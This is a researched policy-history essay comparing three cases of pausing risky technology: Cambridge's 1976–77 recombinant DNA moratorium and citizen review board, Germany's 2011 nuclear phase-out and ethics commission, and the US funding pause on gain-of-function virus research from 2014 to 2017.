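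Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment in his department, including many that nobody considered dangerous. Berg (1976), who had led the scientists' own call for a pause two years earlier, wrote to the council that the research would transform biology and eventually bring great benefits. On 7 July the council instead approved, by five votes to four, a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. The moratorium was a request to the universities, which could continue lower-risk work. The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

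### Nine residents and a narrow question

James Sullivan, the city manager, announced the members on 6 August. In his memo to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he rejected two other designs. He thought that if he mixed supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also considered appointing biologists, but expected to struggle to find any who had not already made up their minds, since the dispute had started among scientists.

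He put the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, in the chair. The vice-chairman was Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. The others were:

- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Sheldon Krimsky, associate director of a policy programme at Tufts University
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
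- Cornelia Wheeler, a former councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker

Later accounts count seven or eight members, and by January Hayes was chairing the board.

An official picked the board's members instead of drawing lots, so it was not a citizens' assembly. Some members were already familiar with the subject. Brusch knew about infection, a field that Ephraim Anderson had found poorly represented at Asilomar. According to Scheffler, Krimsky was aligned with Science for the People, the radical group that had asked the Asilomar participants to continue the moratorium, so Sullivan had not entirely avoided partisans. No member's own research depended on the board's answer.

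Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". It would review the NIH guidelines, containment methods, compliance monitoring and plans for accidents such as fires. It could see laboratory designs, request reports from the universities' safety committees and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. It would then advise the health commissioner. Neither Sullivan nor the council promised to follow the advice.

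The memo set no reporting date, so the end of the moratorium served as the deadline. When the first three months were nearly over, the council voted unanimously for three more (Strike, *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). An expiring moratorium is a fairly good way to get a report read. In Cambridge, the councillors could not shelve the report without also deciding whether to let the universities start work.

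### A hundred hours of evidence

The board met twice a week for more than four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. According to Cambridge Day, members heard both sides and acted like a jury. They also visited the laboratories, and *From Controversy to Cure* reports that the biologist Phillip Sharp recalled hosting them at MIT. Scheffler describes the board as a citizens' court in which the scientists had to show that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

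Taken literally, that standard would have ended the research, because nobody could rule out a hazard that nobody had yet observed. The board still agreed unanimously that P3 work could go ahead with added precautions. Its members seem to have learned to separate reasonable doubt from the mayor's demand for zero risk, a distinction that many speakers at the hearings had missed.

The citizens still had to deal with experts who disagreed. Where the hazard was uncertain, they asked for more protection than NIH did. They took the additional restrictions mostly from other groups that had studied the research, as Hayes said when he presented the report, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. One member compared the final stage to a jury room where people reach consensus by wearing one another out.

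The board put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its charge, much as the organisers of Asilomar had done. But it also argued in its report that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle the balance of risks and benefits alone. It credited its mixed membership with keeping its discussions free of the worry that the universities would lose grants and staff under a ban. That helped the members judge safety on its merits, but it also meant that in 100 hours of work they produced no estimate of what the restrictions would cost, and the council had to weigh that itself.

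### From report to ordinance in seven weeks

The board's report is dated 21 December 1976, four and a half months after Sullivan named the members. The council received it on 5 January. Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by another 90 days and got 30 days.

Both sides praised the board's work. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, said the board had done a highly successful job of educating itself and had shown "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed, though he had one reservation about the rules. Wald's praise is more telling because the board had just made a recommendation he opposed.

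On 7 February 1977, seven months after the moratorium began, the council rejected Vellucci's last attempt at a complete ban and passed the ordinance 9–0. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that all eight of the board's proposals passed. Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines city law and then added to them:

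- Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened (EK2) strain of bacteria.
- Nobody could perform experiments that needed more protection than P3 and EK2 together.
- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, write a safety manual, check the purity of their bacterial strains and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, for instance by monitoring the workers' gut flora, and to report unusual illnesses.
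- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the community.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories.

Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The decision therefore legally bound everyone in the city, including any privately funded laboratory outside NIH's authority.

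### Did the extra rules make sense?

Meselson's reservation was about the requirement to use weakened bacteria. For some experiments, NIH let researchers use an ordinary strain if the laboratory was stricter, but Cambridge no longer allowed this at P3. Meselson thought a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and he doubted that any of the other 12 sites with NIH funding required that combination.

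Hayes replied that the board expected NIH might move some P4 experiments down to P3, and wanted "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher". The idea of requiring weakened strains came from a University of Michigan study, which had recommended them at every level. Michigan's regents had limited the requirement to P3 and P4 to save money. The rule therefore had a technical basis, even if it fit awkwardly with NIH's system of trade-offs.

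The ban on anything above P3 with EK2 hindered scientists more. It ruled out putting unpurified monkey DNA or animal virus DNA into *E. coli*, which NIH allowed under its strictest conditions. David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who had opened the Asilomar conference, complained to his provost that Cambridge forbade research that was legal under NIH's rules. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, conceded that many biologists felt handicapped and that, as far as he knew, nowhere else in the world had such prohibitions. But he thought that scientists who lacked a safe enough organism for an experiment had "a motivation to create" one.

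In hindsight the extra containment was unnecessary, as was much of what NIH required, but the board could not have known that in 1976. The rules on testing and monitoring are easier to defend, because testing and monitoring were cheap and could have shown whether the precautions were too strict or too lax.

The ordinance also had a sensible way to handle new evidence. It adopted future NIH amendments automatically, but if NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the Biohazards Committee had to approve the work first. This arrangement depended on an active committee, and Cambridge did not keep one for long. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that in December 1977, ten months after the vote, the committee was still discussing its goals and taking advice from former board members. By the spring of 1979 it had lost so many members that its chairman warned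 it could no longer enforce the rules. Scheffler adds that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules, which came to light only in 1980, when a company wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

Nothing terrible followed, partly because Harvard and MIT still had to obey NIH to keep their grants. The board depended on specialists from the start. Sullivan told the members in a memo to begin with the NIH guidelines, which had taken biologists about two years to develop, and the board tested those guidelines and added a margin of safety. It also benefited from eminent local scientists who disagreed in public. The case is good evidence that lay people can examine a technical proposal, understand the objections to it and set sensible conditions within five months, but it provides little evidence of how they would manage if nobody had drafted the proposal.

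*A Controversy On Tape*, a study of how people recorded and remembered the Cambridge dispute, observes that Asilomar came to be known as a case of scientific self-regulation and secrecy, and Cambridge as one of openness and public participation. In June 2026, actors restaged the first Cambridge hearing in the room where it took place, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026).

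### Where the research went

The moratorium did little to delay Harvard, where an associate dean said in January 1977 that the P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June. MIT had some P3 laboratories ready and did have to wait. In the meantime, Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT or at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. When the Biohazards Committee inspected Harvard's finished laboratory in October 1978, The Harvard Crimson (1978) noted that looser NIH rules were about to make it unnecessary. Distillations reports that Harvard turned the laboratory into offices.

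Biotechnology companies were free to go elsewhere, and at first they seemed likely to. One of Biogen's investors warned in 1980 that Cambridge's committee would restrict the firm's activities. But Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard or MIT, and its managers noticed that Cambridge, unlike the neighbouring towns, had already had its fight over recombinant DNA. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected only to a yearly review of its permit, which could have shut a plant after the company had spent millions on it. In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance that covered commercial production, with only Vellucci voting against it.

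A second company, the Genetics Institute, first chose a building in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules for gene research. Some 200 residents came to question the plan, and the aldermen would not issue a permit. After another dispute in Boston, the company settled in Cambridge in 1982. Feldman and Lowe (2008) conclude in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's strict ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly setting that anchored the industry.

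Somerville makes this more believable, because it was about as close to the universities as Cambridge but lost the company because it had no settled rules. Still, two firms are a small sample, and Biogen had worked with the city on the 1981 version, so it was not simply accepting what the citizens had written in 1976. Cheap buildings also mattered. *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023) describes how developers converted old factories within walking distance of MIT into laboratories and offered small companies discounted leases. The most successful of these developers was Clem, the councillor who had asked in 1976 why scientists wanted to do this research where so many people lived.

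The rules lasted once companies and lenders had a reason to want them. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), a later version of the ordinance, still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines. By 2024, about ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own regulations.

### One city and two universities

Much of the speed came from local circumstances. The same nine councillors held the hearings, asked for the board, received its report and voted on the law. Massachusetts already gave cities broad powers to prevent threats to public health, and the councillors did not need a minister's consent or a second chamber's vote. The two universities involved had been in Cambridge for decades and could hardly leave over a containment rule.

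Individual scientists could leave Cambridge, at least for an experiment. Ackermann, who steered the board's proposals through the council, said on the night of the vote that the city could not stop the research, because if it tried, scientists would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that Cambridge's rules would delay his work, so he took an important set of gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory.

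## Germany's nuclear moratorium and its ethics commission, 2011

The residents on the Cambridge board had to judge both how dangerous an experiment was and how much danger the city should accept. In 2011 the German government gave those two jobs to separate bodies. Engineers examined the country's 17 nuclear reactors, while a commission of academics, clergy, former politicians and business figures considered whether Germany should go on using them. Each body took about two months. A law requiring every reactor to close by the end of 2022 took effect less than five months after the Fukushima accident.

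### From Fukushima to the phase-out law

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan. The tsunami flooded the emergency generators that should have kept the reactors cool at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three cores melted. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the leaders of the German states with nuclear plants decided to review every reactor and shut the seven oldest for three months, according to an official German report on the website of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2012). An eighth reactor, Krümmel, which had a history of technical problems, also stayed off. Unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974, this one stopped something already running and earning money.

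On 17 March the environment ministry asked the Reactor Safety Commission, its standing panel of independent specialists, for a catalogue of tests and an assessment of the results by 15 May. The panel's chairman presented the results on 17 May. Merkel's new Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply began work on 4 April, finished on 28 May and published its report on 30 May. Öko-Institut (2011), a German environmental research institute, reports that the government decided that same day to close the eight reactors for good, and the cabinet approved the necessary bills on 6 June. Parliament passed the phase-out by a large majority on 30 June, and it took effect on 6 August, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*.

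The Ethics Commission had 17 members. Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister from Merkel's Christian Democrats, chaired it with Matthias Kleiner, an engineer who headed Germany's main research funder. The others included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, specialists in ethics and technological risk, the head of the chemical company BASF, a trade union leader and former politicians from several parties.

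The commission had no representatives of the nuclear industry or environmental groups. Schreurs (2014), a commission member, writes in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* that she believes Merkel left both out on purpose, perhaps to keep the discussion from becoming too ideological. The director of a foundation close to the Green Party apparently refused a seat because the environmental groups had none. The government also drew no members by lot, whereas South Korea did so for its reactor vote in 2017. The commission did hear dozens of experts, and some of its meetings were televised, including a public dialogue on 28 April. The exclusions probably made agreement easier, but the operators, who had the most money at stake, took their case to court instead.

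The engineers were to assess how much stress each reactor could survive, and the Ethics Commission was to judge what followed for a society that had other ways to make electricity. This division of labour was sensible in principle, but the engineers examined only reactors. Comparing nuclear power with its alternatives is also partly a technical matter, and for that the Ethics Commission had to rely on other studies and its own members.

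### What the engineers found

The Reactor Safety Commission assessed how each reactor would cope with events worse than those its designers had planned for. It set a basic level and three higher levels of robustness for most hazards. At Level 3, it considered a failure to cool the fuel or contain the radioactivity practically impossible. An English translation of the commission's main findings accompanies *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), which the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, an American campaign group, submitted to US regulators.

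The German plants did well on the hazards that had wrecked Fukushima. Fukushima could not withstand a tsunami of a size expected about once in a thousand years. The engineers thought such a wave practically impossible in Germany, and every German plant had some margin beyond the flood expected once in 10,000 years. All of them had more emergency generators than Fukushima and at least one additional outside power supply. Biblis A and B, two of the seven reactors the government had just shut, received the top rating for flooding because of their location and layout. Unterweser, another of the seven, could not be shown to meet even Level 1.

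The engineers rated protection against aircraft crashes at three levels. The lowest required a plant to survive the crash of a Starfighter, a small military jet, the next a heavier Phantom fighter or a medium-sized airliner, and the highest a large airliner. Most of the newer plants had shown that they could survive a Phantom, but none had yet proved that it could survive a large airliner. Unterweser, Isar 1 and Neckarwestheim 1 had met only the Starfighter standard, and Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1 still had to supply evidence that they met it. These seven are exactly the "oldest" reactors in the moratorium. The engineers found no overall pattern by age, since operators had fitted some old plants with extra emergency systems, but the government had picked the plants with the least proven protection against aircraft crashes.

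The government had chosen which reactors to shut down two months before it had the evidence, and the evidence was thin. The engineers who reviewed the plants had no time to derive their criteria from scientific analysis, so they mostly postulated them. They finished the criteria after the review had started, so some of the operators' answers did not address them. The ministry had asked whether the reactors' design limits were correct, but the engineers had not yet examined this. They assumed, without checking, that every plant complied with its licence, and they could not assess how well a plant's layers of security would withstand an attack. They also did not think the ratings should be combined into a single score.

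The RSK's 116-page safety review made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors permanently, according to the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, *RSK publishes safety review report*). That restraint was proper, but it left politicians free to cite the review for whatever they preferred. The panel completed its recommendations on Fukushima only in September 2012, 18 months after it started and more than a year after parliament voted. Two months was long enough for a useful first look, but not for the "comprehensive review" that parliament had requested.

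### Risk that nobody can bound

The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply wrote in *Germany's energy transition* (2011) that the risks from German reactors had not changed since Fukushima, only people's perception of them. Perceptions had changed because the accident happened in a technically advanced country, nobody could say weeks later how far the damage would extend, and the reactors' designers had not allowed for the event that caused it. This last failure cast doubt on every calculation that relied on similar design assumptions.

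The members then split over how to assess the risk of a catastrophe. The standard method multiplies the damage from an accident by its probability. A disaster that would cost €100 billion and happen once in 10,000 years counts as €10 million a year, which analysts can compare with the steady toll of mining accidents or air pollution. Some members rejected this method for nuclear power because they thought the worst accident had no definite limit in space, time or social effects, so nobody could put a number on the damage. They also argued that society cannot learn from repeated nuclear failures, as it does with roads and buildings, because even one would be too many. They called this the categorical position, and it leads to giving up nuclear power altogether.

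Other members took what the commission called the relativising position. They argued that no source of energy is free of risk, so a country should compare all the expected consequences of each source, including their probabilities, and that the answer may differ between countries and over time. For Germany in 2011, they concluded that renewable energy and greater efficiency carried lower risks to health and the environment than reactors did.

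As at Asilomar, people who disagreed about the danger could sign the same recommendation, which in this case was to close the reactors within a decade, and sooner if less risky sources could replace them. The commission also wanted the eight idle reactors to stay shut and an independent parliamentary representative to check progress each year. These checks would help determine which plants could close next.

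Schreurs adds that the members discussed how often accidents should be expected. If a reactor has a catastrophic accident once in 10,000 years, the world's roughly 430 reactors should have one about every 25 years, which is the interval between Chernobyl and Fukushima. But at the same rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one accident in almost 600 years, and the engineers had just found the German plants better protected than Fukushima. Closing them would have done little to reduce the risk from the other 413 reactors.

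The compromise depended heavily on what replaced nuclear power. The commission said Germany could not simply switch to fossil fuels, buy nuclear power from its neighbours or ration electricity. Yet coal and imports are the replacements available in the first years after a country closes a reactor. The categorical argument also applies more widely than its supporters wanted, because the harm from climate change has no clear limit in space or time either. The commission recognised this danger and insisted on keeping Germany's climate targets, but a target for 2050 did not settle whether to close a reactor or a coal plant first.

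### Had the government already decided?

Critics said at the time that the Ethics Commission was there to justify a choice Merkel had already made. In May 2011, before the commission reported, the left-wing weekly Jungle World blamed the moratorium on approaching state elections and pointed out that the government had asked the commission how to organise the promised move to an "age of renewable energy". That question left the commission little room to discuss whether to make the move at all. The commission came close to conceding this when it wrote that for much of society the issue was no longer nuclear power "yes or no" but "sooner or later".

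The history supports the critics, because the idea of a phase-out was already old in Germany. Delair and Pellerin-Carlin (2025) trace it to a 1980 report with scenarios for giving up oil and nuclear power, and to the growth of opposition after Chernobyl in 1986. In 2002, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law that limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, which would have closed the last ones in the early 2020s. Merkel's coalition with the Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in December 2010, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. The moratorium came about three months later. The 2011 phase-out was therefore largely a return to the earlier timetable, but with fixed dates and eight reactors closing at once.

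The role of the elections is harder to judge. The Christian Democrats had governed Baden-Württemberg for almost the whole postwar period, but they lost power after the election there on 27 March, and a Green became head of a German state government for the first time. The approaching vote could well explain the haste of the moratorium. It cannot directly explain the phase-out law, because the election took place eight days before the Ethics Commission first met. But the result showed Merkel that her party might lose votes if she switched the reactors back on.

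The timing of the final decision also looks bad. In mid-May The Local reported that a commission was already considering an exit by 2021 and the immediate closure of the eight idle plants, and that the government would decide on 6 June. Ministers announced the permanent closures on the day they received the report. Perhaps they had followed the work closely enough to need no more time, but nothing suggests they were waiting for the report to make up their minds.

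The members' accounts, however, describe real disagreement. The report states that both views of risk had strong support in the commission, and Schreurs recalls long, intense meetings about aircraft, waste, jobs and prices. BASF's Jürgen Hambrecht worried about the cost to industry. There is no reason to doubt these accounts, but members can argue sincerely about a question that someone else has already settled. Schreurs, who favoured the phase-out, does not describe anyone who arrived supporting nuclear power and changed their mind.

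On the basic choice of whether to keep the 2010 extension, the commission ratified a decision that had already been made. Had it recommended keeping the extension, Merkel would almost certainly have refused, because she would have had to restart old reactors against the wishes of much of the public, weeks after her party lost Baden-Württemberg.

Still, the commission gave supporters of Merkel's party, which had opposed the phase-out for a decade, a reason to accept one without admitting that the anti-nuclear movement had been right. Later governments of different parties kept to the decision for 12 years, whereas the 2010 extension, which Merkel's coalition had pushed through against the opposition, lasted only a few months. The commission deserves some credit for this, though nobody can separate its influence from that of Fukushima.

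### In the courts

The government had acted quickly and had not been careful about the law. RWE, which owned the Biblis reactors, sued over the order that the state of Hesse had issued on 18 March 2011. According to Power Magazine, a court in Hesse ruled in February 2013 that the order was unlawful, because officials had not properly heard the company first and had exceeded their discretion. The Federal Administrative Court rejected the state's appeal that December, which allowed RWE to seek damages. No other operator challenged the moratorium. One of them, EnBW, announced in *We are shutting down our GKN 1 nuclear power plant* that it was acting voluntarily, out of respect for public anxiety.

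The phase-out law held up much better in court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) upheld most of it. The court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany, but held that parliament could still respond to the accident because the use of such a risky technology depends heavily on public acceptance. The Ethics Commission's reasoning was similar. The court also held that parliament could cancel the 12-year extension without paying for the lost years, since the operators had done nothing to earn them and had hardly had time to adapt to them.

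The judges found that the fixed closing dates prevented RWE and the Swedish-owned company Vattenfall from producing all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them. The court noted that closing the plants in a different order could have avoided this without delaying the final date, so a few more weeks of work on the schedule might have saved a good deal of money. The judges also found that the government owed some compensation to companies that had invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011, relying on the extension. Parliament had until June 2018 to fix the law, but the same court ruled in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that it had failed to do so. In 2021 the government settled with the operators for about €2.4 billion.

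### What the closures cost

The last three reactors shut down in mid-April 2023, a few months late, because the government had kept them available during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha produced the best-known estimate of the phase-out's cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly data and machine learning to predict how other power plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open, and compared this with how those plants actually ran. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An early version put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. In both versions, the cost far exceeded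 the estimated benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

Supporters of the phase-out correctly point out that renewable electricity has since grown by more than nuclear output fell, but Germany could have built the same wind and solar plants, kept the reactors and burned less coal. Their stronger argument is that the 2002 law would have closed some of the same reactors during the same years, so part of the cost belongs to that law and not to the decisions of 2011. Schreurs argues that avoiding the wider energy transition would have cost more than carrying it out, because of pollution, climate change and the price of fossil fuels. She may be right, but her argument supports renewable energy without showing that the reactors had to close first.

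These figures are a serious problem for the relativising position. The members who held it had agreed to close the reactors on condition that something less risky replaced them, and for several years much of the replacement was coal. The figures cannot refute the categorical position, because its supporters refuse to multiply a catastrophe by its probability.

Germany is still debating nuclear power. In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear specialists told the government that restarting reactors was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

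### The coal commission, 2018–2019

When Merkel's government set up a commission on coal on 6 June 2018, it gave seats to the affected interests, which it had avoided doing in 2011. The 28 voting members included representatives of industry, trade unions, environmental groups and the coal regions. They took almost eight months, compared with eight weeks for the 2011 commission. In January 2019 they agreed, with one vote against, that Germany should stop burning coal for electricity by 2038 at the latest, and by 2035 if possible. The coal regions would receive €40 billion over 20 years. The German Energy Agency (dena) calculated in *A forward-looking conclusion* that the coal and nuclear exits together would remove about half of the country's guaranteed generating capacity in barely 20 years.

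The agreement was expensive because almost everyone who could have blocked it got something. But it did not bind the government, which took another 17 months to pass a law and changed the terms before doing so. The commission had wanted plants that burn lignite, the dirtiest kind of coal, to close at a steady pace, but ministers negotiated a schedule with the operators that left many of the closures until late. They also let a new coal plant, Datteln 4, start up in 2020, although the commission had advised against opening any more. In January of that year, eight former commission members publicly accused the government of breaking the compromise.

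## The US funding pause on risky virus research, 2014–2017

In 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and planned to have a permanent policy within a year. It put both the technical and the ethical questions to one advisory board, whereas Germany had split the questions about its reactors between two bodies. The policy took 38 months, and the government has replaced it twice since.

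### Why officials stopped the money

The research is known as gain-of-function research, an unhelpfully broad name. The U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function as any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity, which includes a great deal of harmless work. The dispute was about the small part of this research that might make a dangerous virus deadlier or help it spread. Supporters said this work could reveal which natural viruses were close to causing a pandemic and help companies prepare vaccines. Opponents replied that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent.

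The argument became public in late 2011, after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Influenza researchers then voluntarily stopped this work for about a year. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories do not make mistakes. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave recent accidents at federal laboratories as the reason for a reassessment.

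On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Officials asked scientists already doing this work with federal or other money to stop voluntarily. Researchers could go on studying natural strains, and an agency head could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had allowed ten of them to resume.

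Like NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, the pause was a condition on federal funding and did not bind anyone who could do without federal grants. It had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would also end with an event rather than on a fixed date, so the time it took to adopt the new policy is relevant to that bill.

### A nine-month plan

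The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert commission that advises federal agencies on biological research with possible harmful uses, to draft recommendations. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, would then hold a conference where other scientists could criticise the draft. Officials allowed six months for these two steps and three more to write and publish the policy.

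| Stage | Completed | Length of stage | Time since the pause began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves a plan for assessing risks and benefits | 5 May 2015 | 6½ months | 6½ months |
| Contractor presents the assessment to the board | 7 January 2016 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Board approves its recommendations | 24 May 2016 | 4½ months | 19 months |
| White House issues guidance to departments | 9 January 2017 | 7½ months | 27 months |
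| Health department issues its framework, and the pause ends | 19 December 2017 | 11 months | 38 months |

When its six months ran out, the board had not quite agreed on a plan for others to study the problem. It approved the plan unanimously in May 2015 (NSABB, 2015). The board took 19 months in all to reach its decision, about three times the original estimate. The government then spent another 19 months on a step for which it had allowed three, so researchers would have waited a long time even if the board had met its deadline.

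The process was reasonably open. According to a working paper by NSABB (2015), the full board met in public five times between October 2014 and January 2016, while two smaller working groups did the drafting. The National Academies held a meeting on the scientific questions in December 2014 and another on the board's draft recommendations in March 2016, according to their *Gain-of-function research summary of the second symposium*. The working group revised its draft after the March meeting, and the board met on 24 May to finalise it.

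### Measuring the danger

NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting company, about $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study with three parts: a numerical estimate of the risk from accidents, a looser rating of the risk from theft and deliberate misuse, and a separate assessment of the benefits. The full report was about a thousand pages long.

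Gryphon estimated how much riskier it was to work with a modified virus than with the natural one. It had little choice but to compare, because laboratories did not systematically report their accidents, and nobody knew how often people made the relevant mistakes or how often a mistake led to an infection. Scientists who tried to calculate the absolute risk got very different answers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu teams, put the risk from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differed by a factor of millions, too much for another few months of modelling to reconcile.

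Gryphon concluded that much of the research added little to the risk of handling natural viruses, while a small part of it could add a lot. It also found that some of the work had benefits, particularly for vaccine production, that other methods could not easily supply. These findings helped narrow the argument by showing that most of the experiments called gain of function did not need a special policy.

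At Asilomar, a ranking of risks had been enough, because everyone could accept stricter containment for the riskier experiments. In 2014 the disputed experiments were already taking place in high-containment laboratories, and the critics questioned whether anyone should do them at all. Knowing that a modified virus is, say, ten times as dangerous as a natural one does little to answer that question unless one also knows how dangerous the natural one is. The board also could not subtract the risks from the benefits, because Gryphon had measured them on different scales.

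NIH's role in the study was also awkward, because it had paid for much of the disputed research and now commissioned the assessment and oversaw the contractor. The board's plan limited how far NIH could steer the result, and there is no sign that NIH tried to. Still, critics who already distrusted NIH had no reason to trust a study it had managed.

### A procedure for each project

The board's task was to recommend a "conceptual approach to the evaluation of proposed gain-of-function studies". That wording made it very likely that the board would design a review process for proposals, which it did.

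In its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), NSABB singled out experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It wanted specialists from several fields to examine each project before an agency funded it. The board accepted that some studies should not be done because their risks would outweigh any benefit, but it did not name any.

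No amount of accident data could have settled where the board should draw that line. Even if everyone had agreed that a project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic and a fair chance of improving a vaccine, they would still have had to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and most of the people exposed to it would live outside the United States. NIH commissioned an ethical analysis alongside Gryphon's study. But the board's members were chosen mainly for their expertise in science, medicine and security, and they had no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk the world should run. Terms such as "risk-benefit assessment" made the decision sound like a calculation they were qualified to do.

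The White House turned the board's advice into guidance for federal departments on 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Barack Obama left office. The guidance was a recommendation, and each department still had to set up its own review. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, issued its framework that December under President Trump, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

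Under the framework, an agency such as NIH first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If its staff thought the project could create or use an enhanced virus of the kind the board had described, they referred the proposal to a committee in the health department. The committee considered whether the researchers could answer the same question more safely, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether the work was ethically acceptable. It then advised the agency, which made the final decision. The framework exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural outbreaks. It applied only to research the department funded, so a company or foundation that paid for its own research could ignore it.

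### Three reviews in private

In roughly its first five years, the committee reviewed only three projects. Few scientists may have wanted to do this kind of research, and the narrow definition guaranteed a small number. But the committee also saw only what the funding agency sent it. NIH had decided that a grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, did not need the department's review, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. Even if that decision followed the rules, an agency with a stake in the research had made it without an outside check. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in the same city, many people were unwilling to trust the agency's judgment. Scientists still disagree about the pandemic's origin, but the case against letting a funder oversee its own grants is the same whatever the origin was.

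The department also did not disclose its reasoning, name the reviewers, or publish their assessments. The public learned from a February 2019 news report in *Science* that the government had approved two bird flu projects. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in *The Washington Post* that officials were funding dangerous experiments without explaining why the benefits justified them. The board had deliberated in public for 19 months, but under the system that followed, outsiders could not see how the government applied the criteria.

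The board came to think that the framework was inadequate. The government asked the board to review it again in 2022, and in early 2023 the board recommended covering any pathogen that researchers might turn into a pandemic threat, even one that was originally fairly mild. This would broaden a definition that came largely from the board's own 2016 report. The board also recommended ending the exemptions for vaccines and outbreak monitoring and making the reviews more open.

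### New policies and a second pause

In May 2024 the White House issued new rules that, for a short time, gave people on both sides of the dispute a policy they could tolerate. The rules required special review for more experiments than before, but according to *Science*'s "White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies" (2024), they were narrower than a proposal from the previous year that had worried many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus. He found them clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would still tell the public little about the research it evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had often warned against impeding useful research, was also fairly positive, though she thought much would depend on how officials interpreted the rules.

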